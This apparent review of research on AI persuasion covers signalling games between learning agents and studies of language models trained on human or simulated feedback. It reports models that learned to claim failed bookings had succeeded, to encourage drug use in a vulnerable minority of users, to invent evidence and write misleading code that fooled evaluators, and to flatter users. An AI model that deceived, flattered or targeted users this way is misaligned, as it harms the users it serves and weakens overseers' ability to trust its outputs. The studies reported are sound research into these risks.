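| Either gradient with obedience constraints | Its own reward, with a penalty for messages not worth following | Near the sender's best policy | Almost 2/3 and just above 0 |

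The first two methods fail, as theory predicts for a professor who can't commit. Training pushes the professor to send the same message for every student, whichever one leads to more hires, and the recruiter then learns to stop hiring. After that, the professor earns nothing whatever it sends, so it has nothing to learn from. Lin and colleagues add that a sender's messages are close to random early in training, which can destroy the receiver's trust before a useful code develops.

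The successful senders used a 1 to mean "strong" in some runs and a 0 in others, but the recruiter always learned to read the code correctly.

### Why a constraint that protects the receiver also pays the sender

The obedience constraint in the letter game compared the recommended action with the alternatives. Lin and colleagues extend it to messages that don't recommend any particular action. In the situations where the sender uses a message, the receiver's response to it must be worth at least as much to the receiver as its response to any other message. For every pair of messages *m* and *m*′, this means

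Σ *d*(*s*) φ(*m* | *s*, *o*) [π(*a* | *o*, *m*) − π(*a* | *o*, *m*′)] *W*ᴿ(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all situations and actions, *d*(*s*) is how often situation *s* occurs and *W*ᴿ is the receiver's expected reward. Suppose the recruiter hires after a 1 and not after a 0, and the professor sends a 1 for every strong student and for a share *q* of the weak ones. The left side for the message 1 is then 1/3 − 2*q*/3, which gives the familiar limit of *q* ≤ 1/2. During training, the sender pays a penalty whenever the left side falls below zero.

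The constraint still allows the recruiter to ignore all messages. If every message gets the same response, the difference in the brackets is zero and the condition holds. The constraint helps earlier, while the recruiter still responds to the messages. As soon as the sender recommends too many weak students, the penalty pushes it to recommend fewer, so the recruiter still benefits from following a 1.

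So the constraint benefits both sides, but the professor gains far more. The recruiter gets little more than a guarantee that following the letters won't leave it worse off, while the professor gets a recruiter who keeps listening, which is worth nearly 2/3 per student to him. In effect, the penalty replaces the promise in Bayesian persuasion. An AI developer could therefore include the receiver's interests in training for purely selfish reasons. If a shop penalised its chatbot for sales that customers regret, customers would have more reason to trust the chatbot, and it could still steer them as long as its advice was still worth taking.

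Lin and colleagues note that a somewhat deceptive signalling policy doesn't reduce the two agents' combined reward in their experiments. It couldn't in the letter game, because hiring a weak student raises the professor's reward by 1 and lowers the recruiter's by 1. Honest letters and the professor's best policy both produce a total of 2/3, divided differently. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the receiver is in a weak position, since it follows advice that is only slightly better than nothing. A recruiter who thought further ahead might force the professor to be more honest by refusing to hire even when the letters were just worth following. Recruiters could also warn each other about professors with a bad record, but Lin and colleagues tested neither idea.

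In their other experiment, on grids of 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 cells, the receiver was rewarded for reaching green apples and the sender for guiding it to red ones. The signalling gradient mattered more there, because each move affected what happened next. On the smaller grid, they also varied whether the receiver could see nothing, its own position, or both its own position and the green apple. The more the receiver saw, the less reward the sender received.

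### A signalling policy that the receiver can see

In Sreenivas and Larson's version of the letter game, the sender commits to one policy for 50 students at a time, and the recruiter sees the policy as well as each letter. A policy sets the chance of recommending a strong student (0, 0.5 or 1) and the chance of recommending a weak one (in steps of 0.05). The sender tries all 63 possible policies and returns to those that have recently earned it the most reward. The recruiter learns from its own rewards whether to hire for each combination of policy and letter.

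In 100 trials of 200,000 letters each, the sender settled on two policies. Under one, (1.0, 0.45), it recommends every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. Under the other, (0.0, 0.55), it recommends no strong students and 55% of the weak ones. The second policy conveys exactly the same information as the first, because the recruiter can simply hire the students without a recommendation, who are all the strong ones and 45% of the weak ones.

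The learned policy is slightly more honest than the theoretical optimum of 0.5 because, at 0.5, the recruiter gains nothing on average by hiring, and a recruiter that learns from experience has no reason to keep hiring. At 0.45, about 53% of recommended students are strong and each hire earns the recruiter about 0.05.

If the recruiter always followed the letters written under this policy, the professor would earn 0.63 per student and the recruiter 0.03. The actual averages were 0.54 and 0.06. Experimentation probably explains much of the gap, because the professor's average fell further, to 0.45, when Sreenivas and Larson gave it a finer set of policies to try. The professor still received about nine tenths of the combined reward, though it was instructed only to maximise its own.

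### Apples and diamonds

In the letter game, the conflict of interest is fixed. Sreenivas and Larson also built a *grid world*, a simulated environment of 10 × 10 cells, in which they could vary both the conflict and the receiver's own information. The grid always contains one apple and one diamond. When the receiver collects one, another of the same kind appears elsewhere. The receiver moves around the grid and gets 1 point per apple and nothing for diamonds. The sender sees the whole grid and recommends each move.

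An angle θ measures how far apart the sender's and receiver's interests are. The sender gets cos θ points per apple and sin θ per diamond. At 0 degrees it values only apples, like the receiver. At 45 degrees it values both equally, at 90 degrees it values only diamonds, and at 180 degrees it loses a point for every apple. The receiver sees either the cells next to it (about 10% of the grid on average) or everything within five steps (about 50%).

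The sender's policy is a single number *p*, which it sets at the start of each episode. With probability *p* it recommends the best move for the receiver, and otherwise the best move for itself. The receiver learns when to follow the recommendation. When it doesn't, it moves toward the nearest apple it can see, or at random if it sees none. The table gives average rewards per episode over ten trials.

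| Sender | Receiver's reward, low visibility | Sender's reward | Diamonds | Receiver's reward, high visibility | Sender's reward | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20.81 | – | – | 11.69 | – | – |
| 0° | 53.72 | 53.72 | 3.88 | 53.67 | 53.67 | 3.91 |
| 30° | 45.24 | 50.31 | 27.71 | 48.64 | 43.05 | 7.49 |
| 45° | 33.24 | 49.54 | 45.13 | 46.59 | 32.20 | 7.72 |
| 60° | 11.00 | 49.35 | 62.36 | 43.29 | 18.16 | 8.27 |
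| 90° | −6.26 | 47.67 | 68.50 | 35.34 | −3.42 | 17.82 |
| 180° | −6.22 | −35.38 | 68.33 | 31.83 | −74.83 | 16.45 |

Judging from the number of apples collected, the receiver loses 20 to 22 points per episode whatever the sender does, presumably as a penalty for moving, so rewards can be negative. A receiver alone at low visibility therefore collects almost no apples.

The receiver's own information largely determines which agent loses more reward from the conflict of interest. As the angle goes from 0 to 90 degrees at low visibility, the receiver's reward falls by 60 points and the sender's by 6. At high visibility, the receiver loses 18 points and the sender 57. At low visibility, the receiver's biggest drop among the smaller angles comes between 45 and 60 degrees, where the sender starts to value diamonds more than apples.

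### How a receiver can be better off and still be steered

At low visibility, a receiver with a sender at 90 degrees earns −6.26, which is 14.55 more than it earns alone. It collects nearly 69 diamonds, which are worthless to it, and fewer than 15 apples. It follows the sender because it would otherwise wander almost blind. As it walks from diamond to diamond, it sometimes comes across an apple in a neighbouring cell and can pick it up.

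Sreenivas and Larson derive the least honesty that the sender can get away with. If the receiver either follows all the advice or none of it, following is worthwhile only if

*p* ≥ (*U* − *D*) / (*A* − *D*)

where *U* is the receiver's reward alone, *A* its reward if it always gets the advice that is best for itself, and *D* its reward if it always gets the advice that is best for the sender. The results in the table give rough values for a sender at 90 degrees. With *A* = 53.72 and *D* = −6.26, the limit at low visibility is

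(−20.81 + 6.26) / (53.72 + 6.26) ≈ −0.24

A negative limit means the sender doesn't have to give any honest advice, and at low visibility it usually learned to set *p* to 0. If the receiver alone earns 11.69, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.30. The sender learned to give more honest advice at high visibility, at least for angles below 90 degrees.

Under the formula, the receiver would still do no better than it would alone whenever the limit is above zero, but at high visibility and 90 degrees it earned 35.34. It probably did so well because it could judge each recommendation separately, going for an apple when it saw one and following the sender when it didn't. A receiver's own information thus makes it less dependent on the advice and lets it recognise bad advice.

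The receiver does better with the sender at 90 degrees than with no sender, at both low and high visibility. But this sender provides only about a fifth of the benefit of a fully aligned sender at low visibility, and just over half at high visibility. A company whose product steers its users could likewise truthfully claim that they are better off with it than without it, without revealing how much better off they would be with an honest product.

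A more capable receiver also limits the sender's reward. Sreenivas and Larson repeated the experiment with a receiver that searched the grid systematically when it saw no apple. At low visibility, this raised the receiver's reward without a sender to −11.09. With a sender at 90 degrees, the receiver earned 2.05, and the sender's reward fell from 47.67 to 25.29.

The sender has an advantage in this set-up because it knows the receiver's rewards and can work out the best route for either of them, so it never has to learn what the receiver wants. But it can't stay silent or send meaningless messages. At 180 degrees, doing so would probably have been its best choice, because its reward falls with every apple collected, and the receiver collects fewer alone. The finding that even a completely opposed sender leaves the receiver better off may therefore result from the sender's limited choice of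 policies.

### A sender that never settles

The garage in the cheap-talk example wanted the car owner to order slightly more work than the car needed. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace the garage with a learning algorithm. In their simulations, the amount of work the car needs is one of 21 evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and the algorithm can send one of 21 messages.

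The sender uses *Q-learning*. It keeps a table that estimates the reward from sending each message for each true number. After each round, it moves the estimate it used a little towards the reward it received. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate, but occasionally sends a random one. The receiver doesn't learn. It knows the sender's current policy in every round and chooses the best action given that policy and the message it receives. This action is the average of the true number over all the cases in which the sender would send that message.

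If the sender and receiver have the same interests, the sender learns to communicate well even if its messages mean nothing at first. Suppose that by chance it sends one message slightly more often when the true number is 0.2. The receiver's response to that message moves slightly towards 0.2, so the sender earns more reward by sending it in that case and does so more often. In 1,000 simulations, the sender and receiver always achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit of communication, but the senders never became completely informative. The receiver responds cautiously because any message might be a random experiment, and the sender learns to exaggerate to compensate.

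Calvano and colleagues prove that learning never settles when the sender's and receiver's interests are misaligned. It could settle only on a policy close to an equilibrium of the cheap-talk game, but none of the equilibria is stable under this kind of learning. The proof assumes that the sender experiments only rarely and that its bias exceeds a small threshold (0.025 with 21 numbers).

They simulated biases of 0.1 and 0.2. The sender lumps the highest numbers together under the same messages, and below them its code keeps changing in a cycle that they compare to an escalator. With a bias of 0.1, it works roughly as follows:

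1. Each number starts with its own word. When the true number is 0.3, the garage would like an order of 0.4, so it learns to use the word for 0.4.
2. The same happens at other numbers, and words shift upwards. The owner knows this and orders less when she hears each word, so the garage gains nothing lasting and shifts again.
3. The words for the lowest numbers fall out of use, except in random experiments. Since an experiment can happen at any number, an owner who hears one of these words learns nothing and orders 0.5.
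4. An order of 0.5 is just what the garage wants when the true number is 0.4, so it picks up an abandoned word for that case. The word acquires a new meaning, and the cycle continues.

The code therefore keeps changing, but at any moment most of the lower numbers have nearly distinct words. An owner who knows the current code can work out the true number quite accurately. In the simulations, both sides did better on average than they would in the best equilibrium of the cheap-talk game.

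The sender gains even though its exaggeration never fools anyone. As long as the owner understands the code, the garage's average loss equals hers plus a constant, so more informative messages help both equally. The learning sender keeps exaggerating, but the owner corrects for it each time, and most of the information gets through.

In the cheap-talk game, the number of useful messages is limited only in equilibrium, which this sender never reaches when its interests differ from the receiver's. The sender's benefit depends on details of training, such as how quickly it reduces its experimentation. Reducing it more slowly lowered the sender's payoff when interests differed but helped when they matched.

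### If the receiver doesn't know the current code

The owner in these simulations always knows the code, even while it is changing. Calvano and colleagues describe this as an extreme version of a receiver that learns faster than the sender updates, and show that their results also hold for some receivers that learn quickly without knowing everything. They suggest that a platform such as Airbnb, which recommends prices to its hosts, might be an example. That seems optimistic, because a host sees only a few recommendations and never the policy behind them.

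A short delay before the owner adapts may do her little harm. Suppose the garage has shifted its words by 0.1 and she still uses the old code. For most jobs she orders exactly 0.1 too much, and her average loss is about 0.01. Her loss in the two-word equilibrium was 0.031, so a precise message exaggerated by 0.1 can be better for her than a vague one that she interprets perfectly. The garage gets almost exactly what it wants.

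Calvano and colleagues are more worried about what happens if the owner keeps lagging behind. They conjecture that the sender would over-correct for reactions that had already changed, making its messages more and more extreme, and that communication might break down altogether. They haven't tested this, and have yet to run their planned experiments with people. They also assume that no receiver tries to train the algorithm. They guess that a patient receiver could do so by punishing messages it didn't like, as a far-sighted recruiter might by refusing to hire.

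### Misalignment, information and learning together

How badly the receiver does depends more on what it could achieve without the sender than on the size of the conflict of interest. The professor and the sender at 90 degrees both care about something that is worthless to the receiver, yet the recruiter keeps almost none of the benefit of communication while the receiver with high visibility keeps more than half. The garage can't gain at the owner's expense as long as she knows its code. In both grid experiments, by Lin and colleagues and by Sreenivas and Larson, the sender earned less when the receiver could see more.

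A selfish reward also doesn't reliably produce a successful manipulator. In Lin and colleagues' letter game, a sender trained only on its own reward made its messages worthless. To succeed, it needed a penalty for bad advice. Sreenivas and Larson's sender had a visible policy that it couldn't change for 50 letters at a time, and Calvano and colleagues' sender had a receiver that always understood it. All three arrangements made the messages worth listening to and kept the receiver from ending up worse off than with no messages.

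That protection is much weaker outside the laboratory. The recruiters in these experiments could judge thousands of letters by their results, but someone who buys one vacuum cleaner gets only one result, after the purchase. The sender has far more practice. Turna, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) prove in *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender can also learn faster by reusing what it has learned in similar games. In the letter experiments, a 1 meant nothing until the sender's behaviour gave it a meaning, so recruiters could not take it at face value. But a customer who reads that a battery "lasts and lasts" already knows what the words mean, and may believe them before she has any evidence of how the chatbot uses them.

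## Do language models trained on human reactions learn to manipulate?

Unlike the small agents in the letter game, a language model writes in words that people already understand, and it first learned from text full of salesmanship, flattery and argument. Experiments since 2024 show that small language models can learn to mislead both simulated users and real evaluators when this earns them approval. It is less clear how much this happens in commercial products, because the receivers in most of the experiments were language models.

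### How a language model becomes a sender

A chatbot's private information might be a product record, the output of a booking tool or a long document that the user hasn't read. Its signal is the text it writes. It becomes a sender with its own objective once developers train it on how people react to that text, as measured by approval, time spent, sales or votes.

The most common way to train a language model on human reactions is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between an answer's true quality, the rating a busy person would give it, and the reward model's estimate of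 that rating. Training raises the estimate and tends to raise human ratings too, because the reward model reproduces the raters' mistakes, but it may not raise true quality.

Developers can also train models on the reactions of their own users, which cost nothing and are closer to what the business wants. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can then learn which tricks work on each kind of user, because users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training on raters' judgments can only teach it tricks that work on raters in general.

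### What simulated users rewarded

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with new conversations.

In one test, the user asked the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In other conversations it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. As with the vacuum cleaner, the sender knew something the receiver didn't, and the receiver gave her rating before she could find out.

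The other tests covered therapy, advice and politics. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, sometimes with practical tips, because they approved of encouragement. When users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more of them went ahead. It got better ratings this way because users in this simulation enjoyed the harmful choice at first, a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. On political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed.

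Before training, the model mostly behaved well, though it behaved badly in some of the advice conversations and often agreed with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Filtering the training data and adding safety training only partly helped.

### Targeting a small minority

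Most people who tell a therapist about a drug problem don't want encouragement to keep using drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only a small share of users who rewarded such encouragement. Even when this share was 2%, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% proper advice.

A simple calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose 2% of users reward encouragement and the rest reward sound advice, and the chatbot scores 1 whenever it gives a user the kind of answer she rewards and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.02 if it encourages everyone, 0.98 if it gives everyone sound advice, and 1 if it can tell the two groups apart and answer each accordingly. The extra 0.02 is small, but nothing in training works against it, because a chatbot that can recognise the minority loses no approval from anyone else.

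The chatbot thus learned to tell credulous receivers from the rest and treat them differently, which the professor in the letter game would have struggled to do. It relied on a description of each user's character, which suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. The targeting still emerged when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. But a language model had written all the descriptions to order, and real users probably don't fall into such clear groups.

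### Approval from real people

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing real people that its wrong answers are right. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more when they judged correctly. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

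| Task | What the model earned reward for | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions | Predicted votes from a public site that compares chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

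The models gave barely any more correct answers after training than before. The acceptance rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both times, so a change in which questions it failed doesn't explain the rise.

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, including statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support them, and argued for them more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the tests evaluators made up on the spot. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, but made more mistakes in judging them.

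Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them directly for correctness. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which hardly anyone can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues chose the two simple tests because a pilot study showed that evaluators relied on tests like these, so the reward closely matched the evaluators' own shortcut. The second question-answering result is the most relevant to ordinary practice because its reward came from a widely used source of human preferences.

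### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the largest comparison of the studies discussed here, covering eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had ruled that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The human figure for those posts is 0% because they were selected for that ruling. General requests for advice allow a fairer comparison with people, and there the models endorsed users' actions 48% more often.

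In three experiments with 2,405 participants, the study also found that people rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the models that wrote them more and were more willing to use those models again. Yet the replies left people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. Training a model on ratings or return visits might therefore reward sycophancy.

That last step is an inference, because these experiments measured finished models and people's preferences, not the effect of a reward. In the political test by Williams and colleagues, agreement with users rose during training on user feedback, which provides some of the missing evidence. But agreement was already high at the start, and Williams and colleagues note that nobody has established how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the human text that models learn from first.

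### Competing for customers, voters and readers

A sender may also have rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write competing messages about the same Amazon product, candidate for the US Congress or news story. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a short biography, commented on two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called *text feedback*, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

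They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-4o check messages about new products, candidates and stories for five kinds of harm. The table shows how often GPT-4o found these harms before and after training with text feedback. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the simulated people had only demographic profiles.

| Harm | Qwen | Llama | Average relative change with the second audience |
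|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +18.0% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +9.2% |

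Most rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one sales pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which wasn't in the product description. But most of the harms remained uncommon, and the increases in campaign disinformation and harmful encouragement disappeared on average with the second audience. Populist rhetoric, the most frequent of the five, isn't necessarily false or manipulative.

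The trade-off was less clear than El and Zou's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama gained the 6.3 percentage points when trained without text feedback, and with that method its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, less than the variation between repeated checks. The summary also combines results from different models for elections. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single trained model.

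Misrepresentation can't explain much of the commercial success either. After training with text feedback, 2.6% of Llama's pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches had won, they would have raised the model's win rate only about 1.3 percentage points above 50%, but it rose by 5.9 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, unless the check for misrepresentation missed many false claims. In a small test, human annotators agreed with the check on 18 of 20 pitches.

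### Training a model to persuade

In the experiments described so far, persuasion was a side effect of seeking approval or sales. Cheng and You (2025) made it the goal in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They took claims from four collections of arguments and debates, including the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and had one language model (the sender) argue for each claim to another (the receiver). The receiver stated its position before and after on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the difference is the sender's *persuasion gain*. There were 475 test cases, each with either one message or three rounds of conversation.

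The strongest sender Cheng and You tested was DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from 2025. With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, it gained 0.23 points on average with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.04 over three rounds and GPT-4o gained 0.62. Gains tended to be larger when the receiver already had medium or high confidence in the claim. They compare this with Bayesian persuasion, where a sender gains most from a receiver who is close to changing her decision.

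They then trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 2,700 cases. Its reward for each message was the score of the receiver's final position minus the score expected without persuasion. The receiver, again Llama-3.1-8B, didn't learn. The table gives average gains with one message and over three rounds. The trained model's results come from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second algorithm, GRPO, gave similar results.

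| Receiver | Small sender before training | Small sender after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.23 / 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.86 | 0.71 / 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 / 1.34 | 1.45 / 1.67 | 1.48 / 1.81 |

The sender was trained with only one of the three receivers, but training helped with all three, so it had learned more than a quirk of that model. The choice of receiver mattered far more than training, though. Before training, the small sender moved Mistral by 1.21 points with one message, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

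Some of the gains are too large for a receiver that starts from an accurate prior and reasons correctly. As the letter game showed, such a receiver's average belief can't move. If it always picks the point on the scale nearest to its belief, rounding can lower its starting position by at most half a point and raise its average final position by at most half a point, so the average gain can't exceed 1. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that with all three receivers over three rounds, so either the receivers started out too sceptical or they believed too much of what they read.

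The set-up also lacks the commitment that Bayesian persuasion requires, because the receiver saw only the sender's messages and never learned its signalling policy. Cheng and You found that the senders relied mainly on evidence, credibility and the impact of a decision, and that training led to more informative and better calibrated arguments in their examples. They describe their framework as truthful persuasion, but the reward depends only on the receiver's final belief, so an invented fact is rewarded as much as a true one if it shifts that belief equally far.

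### Learned strategy or imitation?

A language model can also imitate manipulative writing, so to attribute manipulation to reward, an experiment has to show that the behaviour changes with what is rewarded.

The strongest evidence comes from the 2% test, in which the trained chatbot gave different advice to otherwise almost identical users, depending on a trait that predicted what they would reward. Mere imitation of manipulative writing would not explain why the advice followed that trait so closely. In a second comparison, the models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness misled people much less than those trained on approval.

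It is harder to say whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. They call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, but warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot arrives at its answers.

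El and Zou's results are more ambiguous. Without text feedback, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches, while its sales hardly changed. The false claims can't have raised sales much, so they may be a side effect of training on enthusiastic pitches. El and Zou compare the trained models with the untrained ones. Adding a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate the effect of training on winning pitches from the effect of training on sales copy in general.

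Models can also exaggerate as soon as someone tells them what they stand to gain. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the role of the garage in the cheap-talk game. None had been trained on the game. Each model received a number between 0 and 1, and the prompt gave it the goal of getting the receiver to choose an action slightly above that number. The model then wrote the receiver a message.

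With a bias of 0.12, theory allows at most two useful words. Without being trained to, the models instead tended to report the true number plus their bias, so that 0.30 became 0.42. Hasani Balyani and colleagues classify this as revealing too much, because a receiver who knows the habit can subtract 0.12 and recover the truth. But a receiver who took the number literally would choose exactly the action the sender wanted. Telling the models to be honest, or to maximise their own payoff, made almost no difference.

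The models could do better when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model, while the others almost never did. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on persuasion games with known solutions, and only two, the reasoning models o3 from OpenAI and DeepSeek-R1, came close enough to the theory to pass. Some models can therefore work out a strategic message without being rewarded for one, so if a developer trains such a model on sales, it doesn't have to find the strategy by chance.

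### From simulated users to real ones

Simulated users may reward things that people wouldn't. A language model may prefer text in its own style, and El and Zou acknowledge that their trained models may have learned from this preference. They also note that real users can check claims elsewhere and punish false ones. A traveller whose chatbot invented a booking will find out by the time she reaches the airport. But her discovery corrects the chatbot only if her later reaction reaches the training data, and a thumbs up at the end of the chat is recorded before she finds out.

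Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated users needn't resemble most real users. If a few real people reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those people, it can learn to target them. It would still need enough feedback from this minority and usable cues to identify them. The researchers didn't test this on people, partly because the test could harm participants.

El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. The close match supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch people will prefer, at least for this task and model. It doesn't show that the false claims worked on people, who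 were choosing between descriptions and not spending money.

For the human check in Cheng and You's study, 45 people read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B. They judged whether the receiver's beliefs had changed in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount, and on the whole they thought so. But they were judging changes in the model's beliefs, not their own, and they saw no conversations with Mistral, a receiver that was easier to persuade.

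Developers can narrow the gap by building the simulation from real behaviour. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model trained on a small, filtered sample of a platform's Chinese-language logs, which recorded 636 million reactions from 2.5 million users. Given a user's history and a new item, the model predicts whether the user will like, share, save or dislike the item, and what comment they might leave. Its predictions can serve as a reward for training another model. This doesn't show that the resulting system manipulates anyone. But a reward built this way would reproduce real users' weaknesses along with their tastes, and a record of likes and shares doesn't show whether people were later glad they had read an item.

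## How strongly do AI messages change what people believe and do?

In experiments, a single text conversation with an AI system has moved people's political opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and has led more people to sign petitions and give away small sums of money. Most of the change in opinion fades within months. Most of these systems were following instructions to persuade and hadn't learned from people's reactions, so the experiments show how much an AI system that tries to persuade people could influence them, but not how often training produces such a system.

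### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals before and after chatting by text with a persuader for about 15 minutes. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or one of six AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows how much agreement rose compared with a control group, which chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

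| Persuader | Preparation | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament for online workers | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
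| AI systems | An instruction to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues they expected to argue best, and the top performers in each skilled group could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI average.

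### Why the AI systems did better

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write messages of human length at human speed, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the groups moved opinions. The experiment changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. A long list of claims might contain the one argument a particular reader finds convincing, or it might simply look like a strong case.

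Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were wrong. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

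A developer that rewards a model for changing minds could therefore end up with one that makes more claims and more errors.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI advantage extended to real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But the canvassers had to work by text, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than agreeing to a monthly payment.

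A second test measured whether people signed petitions. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, UK adults talked to an AI about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

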